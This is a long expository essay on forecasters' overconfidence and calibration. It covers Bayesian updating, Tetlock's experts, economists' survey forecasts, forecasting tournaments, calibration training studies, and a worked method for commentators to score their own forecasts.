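Robin Hanson argues in Cato Unbound that audiences follow commentators mainly to be entertained and to associate themselves with impressive people who hold clear positions. Religion News Service makes a similar point about sport and politics, where many people want to hear that their own side will win. Hanson had heard from a reporter that a large media firm in Washington abandoned a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers weren't interested. This account is second-hand, but it is some evidence against the idea that readers' only problem is a lack of information. If Hanson is right, publishing commentators'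 accuracy scores will change little unless people also start to think less of those who score badly.

Hanson thinks employers have similar motives. Companies he approached usually accepted that letting employees bet on sales and completion dates would give cheaper and more accurate forecasts, but they weren't interested. An accurate forecast that a project will probably miss its deadline can discourage the people working on it and weaken support for it. Firms may also prefer managers who promise more than they can deliver, because such managers push their teams harder when work falls behind. A manager's overconfidence can therefore help the firm even though it makes forecasts less accurate.

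The check that Tenney and colleagues found probably works best for clients who use forecasts regularly. Laster and colleagues assume that these clients monitor forecasters closely, while occasional users choose whoever did best last time. A fund manager who talks to the same six economists every month can remember which ones were confident but wrong. Someone who picks last year's most accurate forecaster sees one success and may never hear about the forecasts that failed.

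## Whether a good record makes people slower to change their minds

Forecasters who expect too few errors are likely to miss signs that they have just made one. How far they should move when someone disagrees follows from Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the answer is yes / chance of it if the answer is no)

Take the analyst who got 21 of 25 forecasts right, an 84% hit rate, but whose real chance of being right next time was about 65%. The analyst starts with no view on a yes-or-no question, does some research and concludes "yes". A colleague who is right 70% of the time has worked on the question independently and says "no". With the real figure, the odds of "yes" are

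(0.65/0.35) × (0.30/0.70) ≈ 0.80

or a 44% chance, so the analyst should switch sides, just barely. An analyst who takes the 84% at face value gets odds of 2.25, or a 69% chance, and stays with "yes".

This analyst can feel open-minded, having dropped from 84% to 69% because of one colleague's opinion. The analyst even multiplies the odds by the correct amount to account for that opinion. But the analyst has overrated the research behind the original estimate, so the colleague's opinion counts for too little relative to that research.

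### Feeling like an expert

A good record might also make people less willing to listen. Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) proposed in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* that social norms entitle experts to be somewhat dogmatic, so people who feel like experts become more closed-minded. They called this "earned dogmatism" and reported six experiments that supported it.

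Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field* describes one of them. Fifty people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, took either an easy or a difficult general knowledge test, then rated their own open-mindedness. The easy test gave people a very short record of being right, so this experiment is more relevant to forecasters than one that just tells people they are experts.

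In an NPR interview carried by WVAS (2015), Ottati said that people who had just succeeded responded more closed-mindedly than people who had just failed. That comparison can't show whether success made people more closed-minded or failure made them less so. If only failure had an effect, a forecaster who keeps being right would stay as open-minded as before.

The experiment was also small. If 25 people took each test, the groups had to differ by about 0.57 standard deviations to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A real difference of 0.4 would have missed that threshold about 70% of the time, and any significant result would have overstated the effect. It is also a little surprising that all six experiments succeeded, because even if each had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all six would do so only about a quarter of the time.

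In *Direct replications of Ottati et al. (2015)* (2018), Robert Calin-Jageman repeated some of the experiments and found that some ways of making people feel expert made them less open-minded, but others didn't. So feeling expert may make people less open-minded in particular situations, but the effect isn't reliable enough to assume that a run of correct forecasts would produce it.

Questionnaires about closed-mindedness may also be poor predictors of behaviour. In *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, which used a different scale from Ottati's, more dogmatic people were less willing to seek extra information in two studies. But dogmatism explained only about 1% of the variation in that willingness, and the more dogmatic participants were no more confident in their decisions than the others.

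Chaney, Trelohan and Moroz (2025), in *When thinking you're good makes you dumber*, tested earned dogmatism among consumers. Those who thought they knew a lot about a subject tended to be more closed-minded about it, and the most closed-minded of them were those who actually knew little. If forecasters are similar, the ones to worry about are those who think they are better than their record shows, rather than everyone with a good record.

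### How far Tetlock's experts moved

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock measured how much experts changed their minds after real events. According to CXO Advisory, he used Bayes' rule to judge whether they changed their beliefs enough when their forecasts failed. He based this standard on odds the experts themselves had given beforehand, so they could not complain that someone else had decided what the evidence meant.

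For example, an expert might be 80% sure that her theory of a country's politics is right and a rival theory is wrong. She says a coup has a 20% chance if her theory is right and a 60% chance if the rival theory is. Then the coup happens. It was three times as likely under the rival theory, so her odds should fall from 4:1 to 4:3, and her confidence from 80% to 57%.

After surprises like this, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by only 19%, according to jasoncollins.blog. In some exercises, hedgehogs changed their beliefs in the wrong direction, becoming surer of a view that had just done badly.

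These shortfalls add up. The table shows how confident the expert would be after several surprises if she moved the average fox's or hedgehog's share of the prescribed distance each time. The surprises are independent, and each is three times as likely under the rival theory as under hers.

| Surprises so far | Confidence her own odds require | Moving like a fox | Moving like a hedgehog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
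| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 57% | 67% | 76% |
| 2 | 31% | 51% | 71% |
| 3 | 13% | 36% | 66% |

After three surprises, the hedgehog still thinks the theory is probably right, although the odds she gave earlier imply that it is probably wrong. Even the fox is nearly three times as confident as she should be.

An expert sometimes has good reason to change her mind less than her earlier odds require. If the coup happened only because the president had a heart attack, it may be weak evidence for or against either theory. But as with other excuses for failed forecasts, she should be equally ready to discount a forecast that came true by accident. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought negotiate such odds in advance, as bets on their reputations, and receive scores for honouring them, which would leave less room to decide afterwards what a result meant.

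Tetlock's foxes were right more often than the hedgehogs, and they also revised their beliefs about three times as far toward where they should have been. Among these experts, the better forecasters were more willing to change their minds. This comparison doesn't show how success affects any one person, because a fox's style of thinking could produce both the better record and the larger updates.

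### Clinging to old views and overreacting to new ones

Professional economists seem to revise their forecasts too much, but they also hold on to their earlier views too tightly, and the same mistake can cause both.

Adam and colleagues could separate these errors because the Survey of Professional Forecasters let them measure the public news each economist received. The survey form prints the latest official figures right beside the spaces for the new forecasts, so respondents can hardly miss them. The news is the difference between those figures and what the economist had expected them to be in the previous survey. Adam and colleagues split each forecast revision into a part explained by public news, a part explained by the economist's earlier beliefs, and a remainder, which they interpret as private information. They then checked which parts predicted the economist's later errors. If economists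 use their information well, none of them should.

The economists' forecasts stayed too close to their earlier beliefs for all 14 variables at every horizon. For most variables and horizons, the economists also gave too much weight to the remainder and too little to public news.

An economist who underestimates the noise in private information could give too little weight to public information. Suppose the economist forecasts growth from earlier private information, new private information and a new public figure, all equally reliable. Each should get a third of the weight, because under Bayes' rule the weight is proportional to one divided by the variance of the noise. If the economist thinks the noise in private information has half its real standard deviation, each piece of private information gets four times the weight it should have relative to the public figure.

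| | Correct weight | Private noise underestimated by a factor of 2 | By a factor of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier private information | 33% | 44% | 49% |
| New private information | 33% | 44% | 49% |
| Public figure | 33% | 11% | 2% |

The economist seems slow to change the old forecast when official data contradict it, but too quick to change it after talking with a well-placed contact. Adam and colleagues estimate factors of 2 to 5 from the survey. Their model is more complicated than this example, but in both, economists give too much weight to their old beliefs because those beliefs contain private information that they overrated when it was new.

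Adam and colleagues tested the explanation further by replacing each economist's private information with the average across economists, which removes much of the individual noise. Forecast errors fell, as would be expected if people rely too much on their private information.

Broer and Kohlhas add that economists may think their information is better than other people's. This affects how they read the consensus, which the survey publishes well before the next round. An economist who thinks colleagues are poorly informed will tend to ignore the consensus. But the same economist will also expect colleagues to respond only weakly to news, so any movement in the consensus will look like a sign of very big news. If colleagues actually revise by half of any change in the outlook, a 0.5-point rise in the consensus means the outlook has improved by one point. An economist who thinks they revise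 by only a quarter will infer an improvement of two points.

The economist will react too little or too much to public information, depending on which effect is stronger. This would explain why Broer and Kohlhas found both reactions in the survey. Their finding also helps distinguish overconfidence from strategic motives, which can lead forecasters to exaggerate their revisions too. The strategic models Broer and Kohlhas examine predict that economists will either use public information well or overreact to all news, and economists do neither. Adam and colleagues are more cautious and don't rule out strategic motives.

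A consensus forecast that lags behind events doesn't prove that the individual forecasters are stubborn, because the consensus can move too slowly even when individuals move too much. Suppose the outlook improves by one point, and many economists each see a noisy signal of the change. Each should revise their forecast by half the change their signal indicates, but they are overconfident and revise it by 70%. The noise averages out across the group, so the average signal is about one point, but the consensus rises by only about 0.7.

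The survey research pools economists with good and bad records, so it can't show whether the successful ones are slower to change their minds. But it suggests that if success makes economists trust their own information too much, they should become slower to accept public evidence against their forecasts and quicker to act on hunches.

### Often, and in small steps

The four-year intelligence tournament provides better evidence about people with good records because it recorded every change of mind. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 participants who worked alone and could revise their forecasts on 481 questions whenever they liked. The average participant made two forecasts per question, the original and one revision, and a typical revision changed the forecast by 20 percentage points.

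The researchers used one set of questions to split participants at the median by how often they revised their forecasts and by how much, then scored them on another set. The Brier scores here use the original scale, from 0 to 2.

| Revisions | Brier score (lower is better) | Miscalibration (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
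| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

On yes-or-no questions, the miscalibration figures would mean that stated probabilities were typically off by about 3 percentage points for the first group and 11 for the last. So the people who changed their minds often, but not by much, were also the best at judging how often they would be wrong.

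Revising often and revising in small steps seem to help for different reasons. Forecasters who revised frequently started out no more accurate than others, but their final forecasts were much better. They also clicked on more news links and knew more about politics. Those who made small revisions were more accurate from the start, so they had less to correct.

Re-entering the same forecast was associated with slightly lower accuracy, possibly because keeping the same number can amount to changing one's view. If a coup has a 30% chance of happening within a year, and the risk is constant, six months without a coup should lower the chance for the rest of the year to about 16%. A forecaster who enters 30% again has in effect nearly doubled the estimated risk for those remaining months.

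When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the final forecasts with every revision 30% smaller, Brier scores got worse by about 4%, so it would be a mistake to conclude that forecasters should shrink their revisions. Making revisions 20% to 30% larger improved scores by 0.3%, and about 65% of participants would have gained from larger revisions. By this test, people moved slightly too little. But by a different test, which compares how much forecasts moved with how uncertain they were to begin with, people moved too much on average, and only those who made small revisions moved about the right amount.

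Participants could see their scores and rankings throughout, so those with good records knew they were doing well. Forecasters with better (lower) Brier scores on one half of the questions made smaller revisions on the other half (the correlation between score and revision size was 0.45) and revised more often (−0.32). They were about as likely as anyone else to re-enter an old forecast (0.04). The researchers split the questions at random rather than by date, so these correlations can't show how a person changed after doing well.

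The superforecasters, whom the organizers had named as the top 2%, are the most telling case. After getting that title, they averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and typically revised by 11 points. That comes to roughly 45 points of movement per question, compared with about 20 for ordinary participants. Being told that they were among the best evidently didn't stop them from changing their minds. But they were unusual people, and they now worked in teams, where colleagues could point out what they had missed. They might have revised even more without the title.

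There is little evidence on the effect of actual track records. Ottati's participants had only a few minutes of success, Tetlock compared styles of thinking, and Adam and colleagues didn't sort economists by past accuracy. The analysts who moved away from the consensus after four good quarters had real records, but they may have moved for other reasons. None of these studies compared how much the same people change their minds in response to the same kind of disagreement before and after they build a good record.

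### When standing firm is right

A person with a good record should change their view less than others when a less reliable person disagrees. The table shows how confident a forecaster should be in a yes-or-no answer after hearing from people who disagree, if each of those people is right 60% of the time and everyone's errors are independent.

| People who disagree | Forecaster who is right 90% of the time | Forecaster who is right 70% of the time |
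| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 70% |
| One | 86% | 61% |
| Two | 80% | 51% |
| Three | 73% | 41% |
| Six | 44% | 17% |

The first forecaster should switch sides only when six people disagree, and the second when three do. A forecaster who belongs in the second column but uses the first column's threshold will not switch when three, four or five people disagree, even though the evidence then favours the other side.

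When forecasting a quantity, how far a forecaster should move toward a colleague's estimate depends on the size of each person's typical error. If the forecaster expects 3% growth, the colleague expects 5%, and the forecaster's errors are typically half as large, the best combined estimate is 3.4%, a fifth of the way toward the colleague. If they are equally accurate, it is 4%. The forecaster should ignore the colleague completely only in special cases, such as when the colleague's errors are twice as large and have a correlation of 0.5 with the forecaster's own. The colleague is then making much the same mistakes with extra noise added.

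Six critics who all read the same article may deserve little more weight than one, however many messages they send.

A critic's poor record matters much less when the critic points out a fact. A junior analyst who is usually wrong may still have read a report that the forecaster missed. If the analyst says that factory orders fell sharply this morning, the forecaster can check the figure and should then give it the same weight whoever reported it.

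The accuracy figure also has to come from similar questions on which people disagreed. The commentator with 200 calls was right 89.5% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time when going against the consensus. When most informed people disagree with the commentator, the 40% figure applies, so the commentator should usually give way.

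## What brings confidence closer to accuracy

Some professional forecasters know their own error rates well, and weather forecasters are the standard example. US public forecasts have included rain probabilities nationwide since 1965 (Winkler and Murphy, 1975, *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*). In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) described routine and experimental probability forecasts of rain and of daily high and low temperatures. They concluded that forecasters could make these forecasts reliably, which in meteorology means that the probabilities are well calibrated.

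Weather forecasters did not always manage this, as the overconfident rain forecasts that Brier tabulated in 1950 show.

Weather forecasters' errors are easy to count. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's rain every day answers 365 very similar questions a year, can't skip the awkward ones, and learns each answer within a day or so. If she gives a 30% chance of rain on one day in ten, after two years she has about 73 such forecasts and can check whether it rained on roughly 22 of those days. An economist who gives a 30% chance of recession every January would need 73 years to make as many forecasts.

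In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel add racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players to the list of well-calibrated groups, and note that all of them get timely feedback. But these groups also get a lot of practice on similar questions with clear answers, so their good calibration doesn't show that feedback alone is enough.

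### A tournament with political questions

The intelligence tournament that Moore and colleagues analyzed gave amateurs some of the same advantages on much less regular subjects. Its sponsor chose 344 questions that mattered to US policy and had clear outcomes, such as whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. It avoided events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely, so the questions were hard.

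The forecasters had to give a probability for every possible outcome, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. They could revise their forecasts whenever they liked, so 2,860 people made nearly half a million forecasts. They also saw their Brier scores and a leaderboard. Those who stayed for a year and made at least 25 forecasts received $150 or $250.

Moore and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to get an hour of training or none. The training advised people to ask how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, and use statistical models where they could. It also warned against overconfidence and excessive caution, and included a quiz that compared people's confidence with their results.

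Overall, the forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time.

| | Confidence | Hit rate | Overconfidence, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training helped mainly by lowering confidence, and teamwork mainly by raising accuracy. Teamwork without training made people slightly more confident, and their overconfidence fell from 4.3 points to 2.8, a drop too small to rule out chance. The benefits of an hour's training lasted through the forecasting year, which surprised the researchers. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that training of under an hour also improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in this series of tournaments.

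Earlier research found that group discussion can make people more overconfident. Moore and colleagues suspect that their teams avoided this because the members were strangers who never met and had no reason to work together except to be accurate. A newsroom or a bank's research department may not get the same benefit, since people there also have to get along and impress the boss.

Forecasters were overconfident at the top of the scale, even though the average gap was small. They claimed complete certainty in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of these came true, and about 6,000 were wrong. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true more often, 90% of the time. Extreme forecasts did worst when people made them soon after a question opened.

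Overconfidence also varied between individuals, even among trained team members, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points around an average of 0.7. Much of that variation may be luck. The average forecaster answered 65 questions, and with a hit rate of 63%, chance alone would move a person's result by about six points in either direction. So 65 questions each are enough to measure a large group's calibration, but too few to show whether one member is mildly overconfident.

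### Was it the feedback?

Everyone in the tournament got feedback, so the experiment couldn't test its effect. But feedback probably wasn't the main cause of the forecasters' good calibration, because they were well calibrated from the start, and those with two or three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than those with one.

Moore and colleagues left out the superforecasters in the second and third years, so the experienced groups were missing some of their best members, which could hide a small improvement from experience. But people who did badly may have been more likely to quit, which would make experience look more useful than it was.

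Even the untrained people who worked alone were only 4.3 points overconfident, compared with 12 for Tetlock's experts. Something other than training or teamwork must explain most of that difference, and Moore and colleagues admit that their results offer few clues about what. The format may have helped, because having to assign a probability to every outcome makes it harder to forget the alternatives. Knowing from the start that they would be scored may have helped too. The forecasters also had less to gain from bold claims than people who appear on television or sell books.

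The sample was also unusual. The median age was 35, 83% were men, and 63% had a master's degree or a doctorate. Most spent several hours a week forecasting for very little money. Public commentators may be as well educated, but they are probably less keen to have their forecasts scored. Moore and colleagues doubt that age or education explains the forecasters' good calibration, since both only weakly predicted performance within the tournament.

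The tournament's forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.14 in the last week of each question, close to the 0.13 that weather forecasters averaged for next-day rain in the 1970s. This is impressive, but similar Brier scores don't mean that the two groups knew their error rates equally well.

### When feedback helps and when it doesn't

Experiments on feedback alone have given mixed results. *Performance feedback* compares people's confidence with how often they were right over many questions. *Outcome feedback* gives them the right answer after each question, and is likely to do little for calibration because a single miss is weak evidence of overconfidence.

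In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people learned to use probabilities better, even when the training was cut to three sessions. But the skill carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

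More recent studies have tried to automate calibration training. Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023), in *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, gave people individual feedback on their forecasts of baseball games in one experiment and a modified blackjack game in another. The training lowered confidence, which reduced overconfidence and improved calibration in the blackjack experiment. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 students make 52 football forecasts and found that less than half an hour of training with an app modestly reduced overconfidence.

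In a larger test, neither of two kinds of feedback improved people's calibration. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran two experiments with 610 and 871 people, who chose the larger of two cities and said how sure they were. One group learned whether each answer was right. Another also got a score for each answer, based on an easier-to-read version of the logarithmic score, and learned after each block of questions how over- or underconfident they had been. People with a more open-minded style of thinking were better calibrated overall, but they didn't improve either.

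So a well-designed score isn't enough to teach people what their probabilities should be. The studies that found improvement and those that didn't differ in their tasks, feedback and duration, and it isn't clear which difference matters most.

### Making the errors look bigger

Mannes and Moore (2013), in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, measured confidence without asking for probabilities or intervals. They asked people to estimate the local high temperature on randomly chosen days, and rewarded good estimates with tickets for a prize draw. In some rounds, a close estimate earned tickets whether it was too high or too low. In others, underestimates earned none, and in the rest, overestimates earned none.

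When only overestimates are rewarded, people should aim high, and the less they know, the higher they should aim. The same reasoning applies to catching a train. Suppose a traveller's journey time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten minutes. To have a 90% chance of being on time, he should allow about 13 minutes more than the average journey. If he thinks the standard deviation is only five minutes, he will allow about six extra minutes and be late 26% of the time instead of 10%.

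In a study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, participants adjusted their temperature estimates in the right direction but not far enough, so they acted as if they knew more about the temperature than they did. This overprecision persisted when they received ordinary feedback on their errors, and stopped only when the researchers exaggerated those errors by a factor of 2.5.

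This is useful evidence of how strongly people discount their own errors, but inflating those errors is a poor remedy. Forecasters can't fool themselves with inflated errors for long, and those who already take accurate feedback seriously would become underconfident.

A single accurate sentence did bring confidence closer to accuracy in a more recent experiment. Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2026), in *Overprecision and (Ir)rational Inattention*, showed 1,200 Germans group photographs and asked them to estimate the average age of the people in each. Participants also said how many years off they expected to be. For a picture of physicists at the 1927 Solvay Conference, they expected to be off by an average of 5.2 years but were off by 11.

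After five pictures, a randomly chosen two-thirds of participants learned whether most of their estimates had been closer to the truth or further from it than they expected. Those who had underestimated their errors became less overprecise on the next five pictures than similar people who got no feedback. Those who had overestimated their errors became more confident, so the feedback did not simply lower everyone's confidence.

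Feedback also affected how people used new evidence. For the second set of pictures, participants could revise their estimates after seeing the ages of 15 people in the photograph. People who had been overprecise moved about 58% of the way toward the average of those ages without feedback, and about 66% with it. With feedback, someone who had guessed 56 and then saw ages averaging 46 would revise to about 49 instead of 50. The effect is small and passes the usual statistical threshold only because the researchers had predicted its direction in advance. Still, it is direct evidence that people who learn about their own overconfidence become more willing to change their minds.

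Bosch-Rosa and colleagues asked participants how many years off they expected to be, which may be easier to think about than a 90% interval. The survey took a median of 13 minutes, so we can't tell from it whether the effect would last a week. As in the research that showed investors their past returns, participants had little at stake in being right.

### Lower confidence or better judgment

Training that only makes people less sure of everything will help overconfident people and harm the rest. Kelly and Mandel found signs of this when they tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours and includes repeated quizzes with both kinds of feedback. Before and after the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements comparing the populations of two cities, and gave 90% confidence intervals for the populations of 20 cities.

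The analysts were badly overconfident in their intervals and underconfident about the true-or-false statements. The course greatly improved their intervals but made them even more underconfident about the statements. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely than the rest to improve on the other.

After the course, overconfidence averaged over both tasks had fallen from 21 points to one, but that average combines errors in opposite directions that nearly cancel out. We can calculate from Kelly and Mandel's averages that the analysts were at least 12 points underconfident about the statements and at least 14 points overconfident in their intervals. If Kelly and Mandel had tested only the intervals, they would have concluded that the course was highly effective. The study had no untrained control group, but practice alone would not obviously lower confidence on both tasks.

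The course's materials may be partly responsible. They discuss overconfidence far more than underconfidence, and they ask people to assume that their answer is wrong and explain why, which is a good way to lower confidence whether or not it is too high. Ma, Shi and colleagues tested a similar exercise, called "Think the Opposite", in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024). The exercise and feedback on calibration each brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy than in a control group, but people found the exercise more demanding and liked it less.

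A November 2026 experiment produced a similar change in overall confidence, with only a short introduction to probability as instruction. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. For the first 100 images, they saw the correct answer after each judgment. For the next 100, they saw the prediction of an AI system that was right about 94% of the time. They then judged new images without help, for a chance at a $4 bonus that depended on their Brier score.

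Three groups of 100 people saw the same AI system's predictions, each in a different form. One group saw the system's original probabilities, which were too close to 50% given how accurate it was. Another saw corrected probabilities, which matched its accuracy and so were close to 0% or 100% for most images. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

The group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated, while the other two groups stayed about as miscalibrated as before. In the group that improved, miscalibration fell from 0.063 to about 0.041 on the same squared scale as the Brier score, which means that probabilities were typically off by 25 percentage points before and 20 after. On the fitted average curve, people in this group who were 90% sure were right about 65% of the time before they saw the AI's predictions and about 77% afterwards.

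The participants learned to be less sure in general, but not which cells to doubt more. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups, and the group with the cautious display did not reliably gain more than the others. The cautious AI presumably helped because it showed confidence levels close to those novices should report. The corrected probabilities were right for a system with 94% accuracy but much too high for people with 70% accuracy.

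A commentator who copies the tone of a very accurate source could make the same mistake. But this evidence comes from one visual task in one session, and showing cautious probabilities to people who were already too cautious would probably make their confidence less accurate. Anyone choosing a remedy therefore needs to know whether they are overconfident or too cautious, and whether that changes with the kind of question.

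### How a commentator could keep score

Commentators can measure their own error rates with a spreadsheet and a colleague's help. They write down each forecast as a claim with a deadline and a probability. "The economy is heading for trouble" might become "official figures will show GDP falling in two consecutive quarters before the end of 2028", with a probability of 30%, which is the same as being 70% confident that they won't.

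The course that Kelly and Mandel tested includes a method for choosing a confidence level. You imagine choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if your forecast is right and a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to your stated confidence. If you prefer the wheel, your stated confidence is too high, and if you prefer the bet on your forecast, it is too low.

On the day of a forecast, the commentator also records what most informed people expect and how sure they seem, perhaps from a survey or a prediction market. The commentator can later use this record to sort the forecasts by difficulty and by agreement with the consensus, without being influenced by how they turned out. When the deadline passes, a colleague grades the claim without seeing the probability the commentator gave it. If the wording is too vague to grade, the colleague drops the claim, even if the commentator feels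 it came true.

Suppose the commentator makes two forecasts a week and has 240 graded forecasts after a little over two years. A question counts as easy if the consensus probability of one answer was at least 85%.

| | Forecasts | Stated confidence | Errors expected | Usual range from luck | Errors made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, with the consensus | 100 | 90% | 10 | 4–16 | 6 |
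| Hard, with the consensus | 80 | 70% | 24 | 16–32 | 29 |
| Easy, against the consensus | 10 | 80% | 2 | 0–4 | 4 |
| Hard, against the consensus | 50 | 80% | 10 | 5–15 | 24 |
| All forecasts | 240 | 81% | 46 | 35–57 | 63 |

For n independent forecasts with confidence p, the expected number of errors is n(1 − p), and luck usually keeps the actual number within two standard deviations of that, where

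standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))

For the 50 hard forecasts against the consensus, the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.8. The commentator made 14 more errors than expected, which is five standard deviations. As in the earlier example of 200 calls, the forecasts against the consensus are the problem. The other three groups are within the usual range.

If the probabilities vary within a group, the commentator can add up the chances of error instead. Forecasts made with 90%, 80% and 60% confidence contribute 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 expected errors. Alternatively, the forum post *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* suggests comparing a forecaster's actual score with the score her own probabilities implied. Someone who is 80% sure expects a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. On the 50 hard contrarian forecasts, the commentator's actual score was 0.33, about twice as bad.

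### How many forecasts each group needs

A group of forecasts can fall within the usual range and still be poorly calibrated, because large errors can go undetected when the group is small. The table shows roughly how many independent forecasts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting overconfidence of a given size at the conventional 5% significance threshold.

| Stated confidence | 5 points too high | 10 points too high | 20 points too high |
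| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 675 | 170 | 45 |
| 80% | 530 | 135 | 35 |
| 90% | 315 | 85 | 25 |

With 50 forecasts at 80% confidence, the commentator could reliably detect overconfidence of about 17 points or more. With ten forecasts, the overconfidence would have to be about 38 points, so the easy contrarian group is nearly useless on its own and it makes sense to combine it with the hard one. Collecting 135 hard contrarian forecasts at the same pace would take about six years. Very high confidence is even harder to check. By the 3/n rule, someone who says 99% needs about 300 correct forecasts in a row to support that figure.

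Forecasts that depend on one another provide less evidence about a commentator's error rate. If the results of any two of the 50 forecasts have a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the number of errors rises from 2.8 to about 5.3, and 14 extra errors are still hard to blame on luck. With a correlation of 0.2, it rises to about 9.3, and a single mistaken view of the economy could easily explain all 14. The commentator can reduce this problem by forecasting on several unrelated subjects, but should also check the results for each subject separately, because calibration learned on one task may not carry over to another.

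### Adjusting the next forecast

The simplest correction is for forecasters to replace their stated confidence with how often they have been right at that level. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone who finds they are right 65% of the time when they feel 80% confident, and starts saying 65% instead.

With only a few dozen forecasts, this may go too far, because of regression toward the mean. A compromise is to treat the original confidence as if it were a certain number of earlier forecasts. If the commentator counts it as 20, the 60 contrarian forecasts, of which 32 were right, give

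(32 + 0.8 × 20) / (60 + 20) = 60%

The number 20 is a judgment, and someone who had little reason for the original 80% should use a smaller number. Either way, the commentator should now say about 60% when going against the consensus, and expect 20 errors rather than 10 in the next 50 such forecasts.

A commentator with 240 forecasts should check the results regularly instead of waiting for all of them. Kadane and Lichtenstein showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) that forecasters who know the outcome of every earlier event before making the next forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Someone who publishes 50 forecasts every January and grades them in December can't use the first result to correct the fiftieth forecast, so it helps to include some claims that will resolve within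 weeks.

Lowering every probability by the same amount would be quicker, but it would correct only the total number of expected errors. The commentator made 63 errors in 240 forecasts, 17 more than expected, so subtracting seven points from each stated confidence would make the totals match. The commentator would then expect 17 errors on the easy questions where everyone agreed, but make six, and would still expect only 13 or 14 of the 24 errors on the hard contrarian questions.
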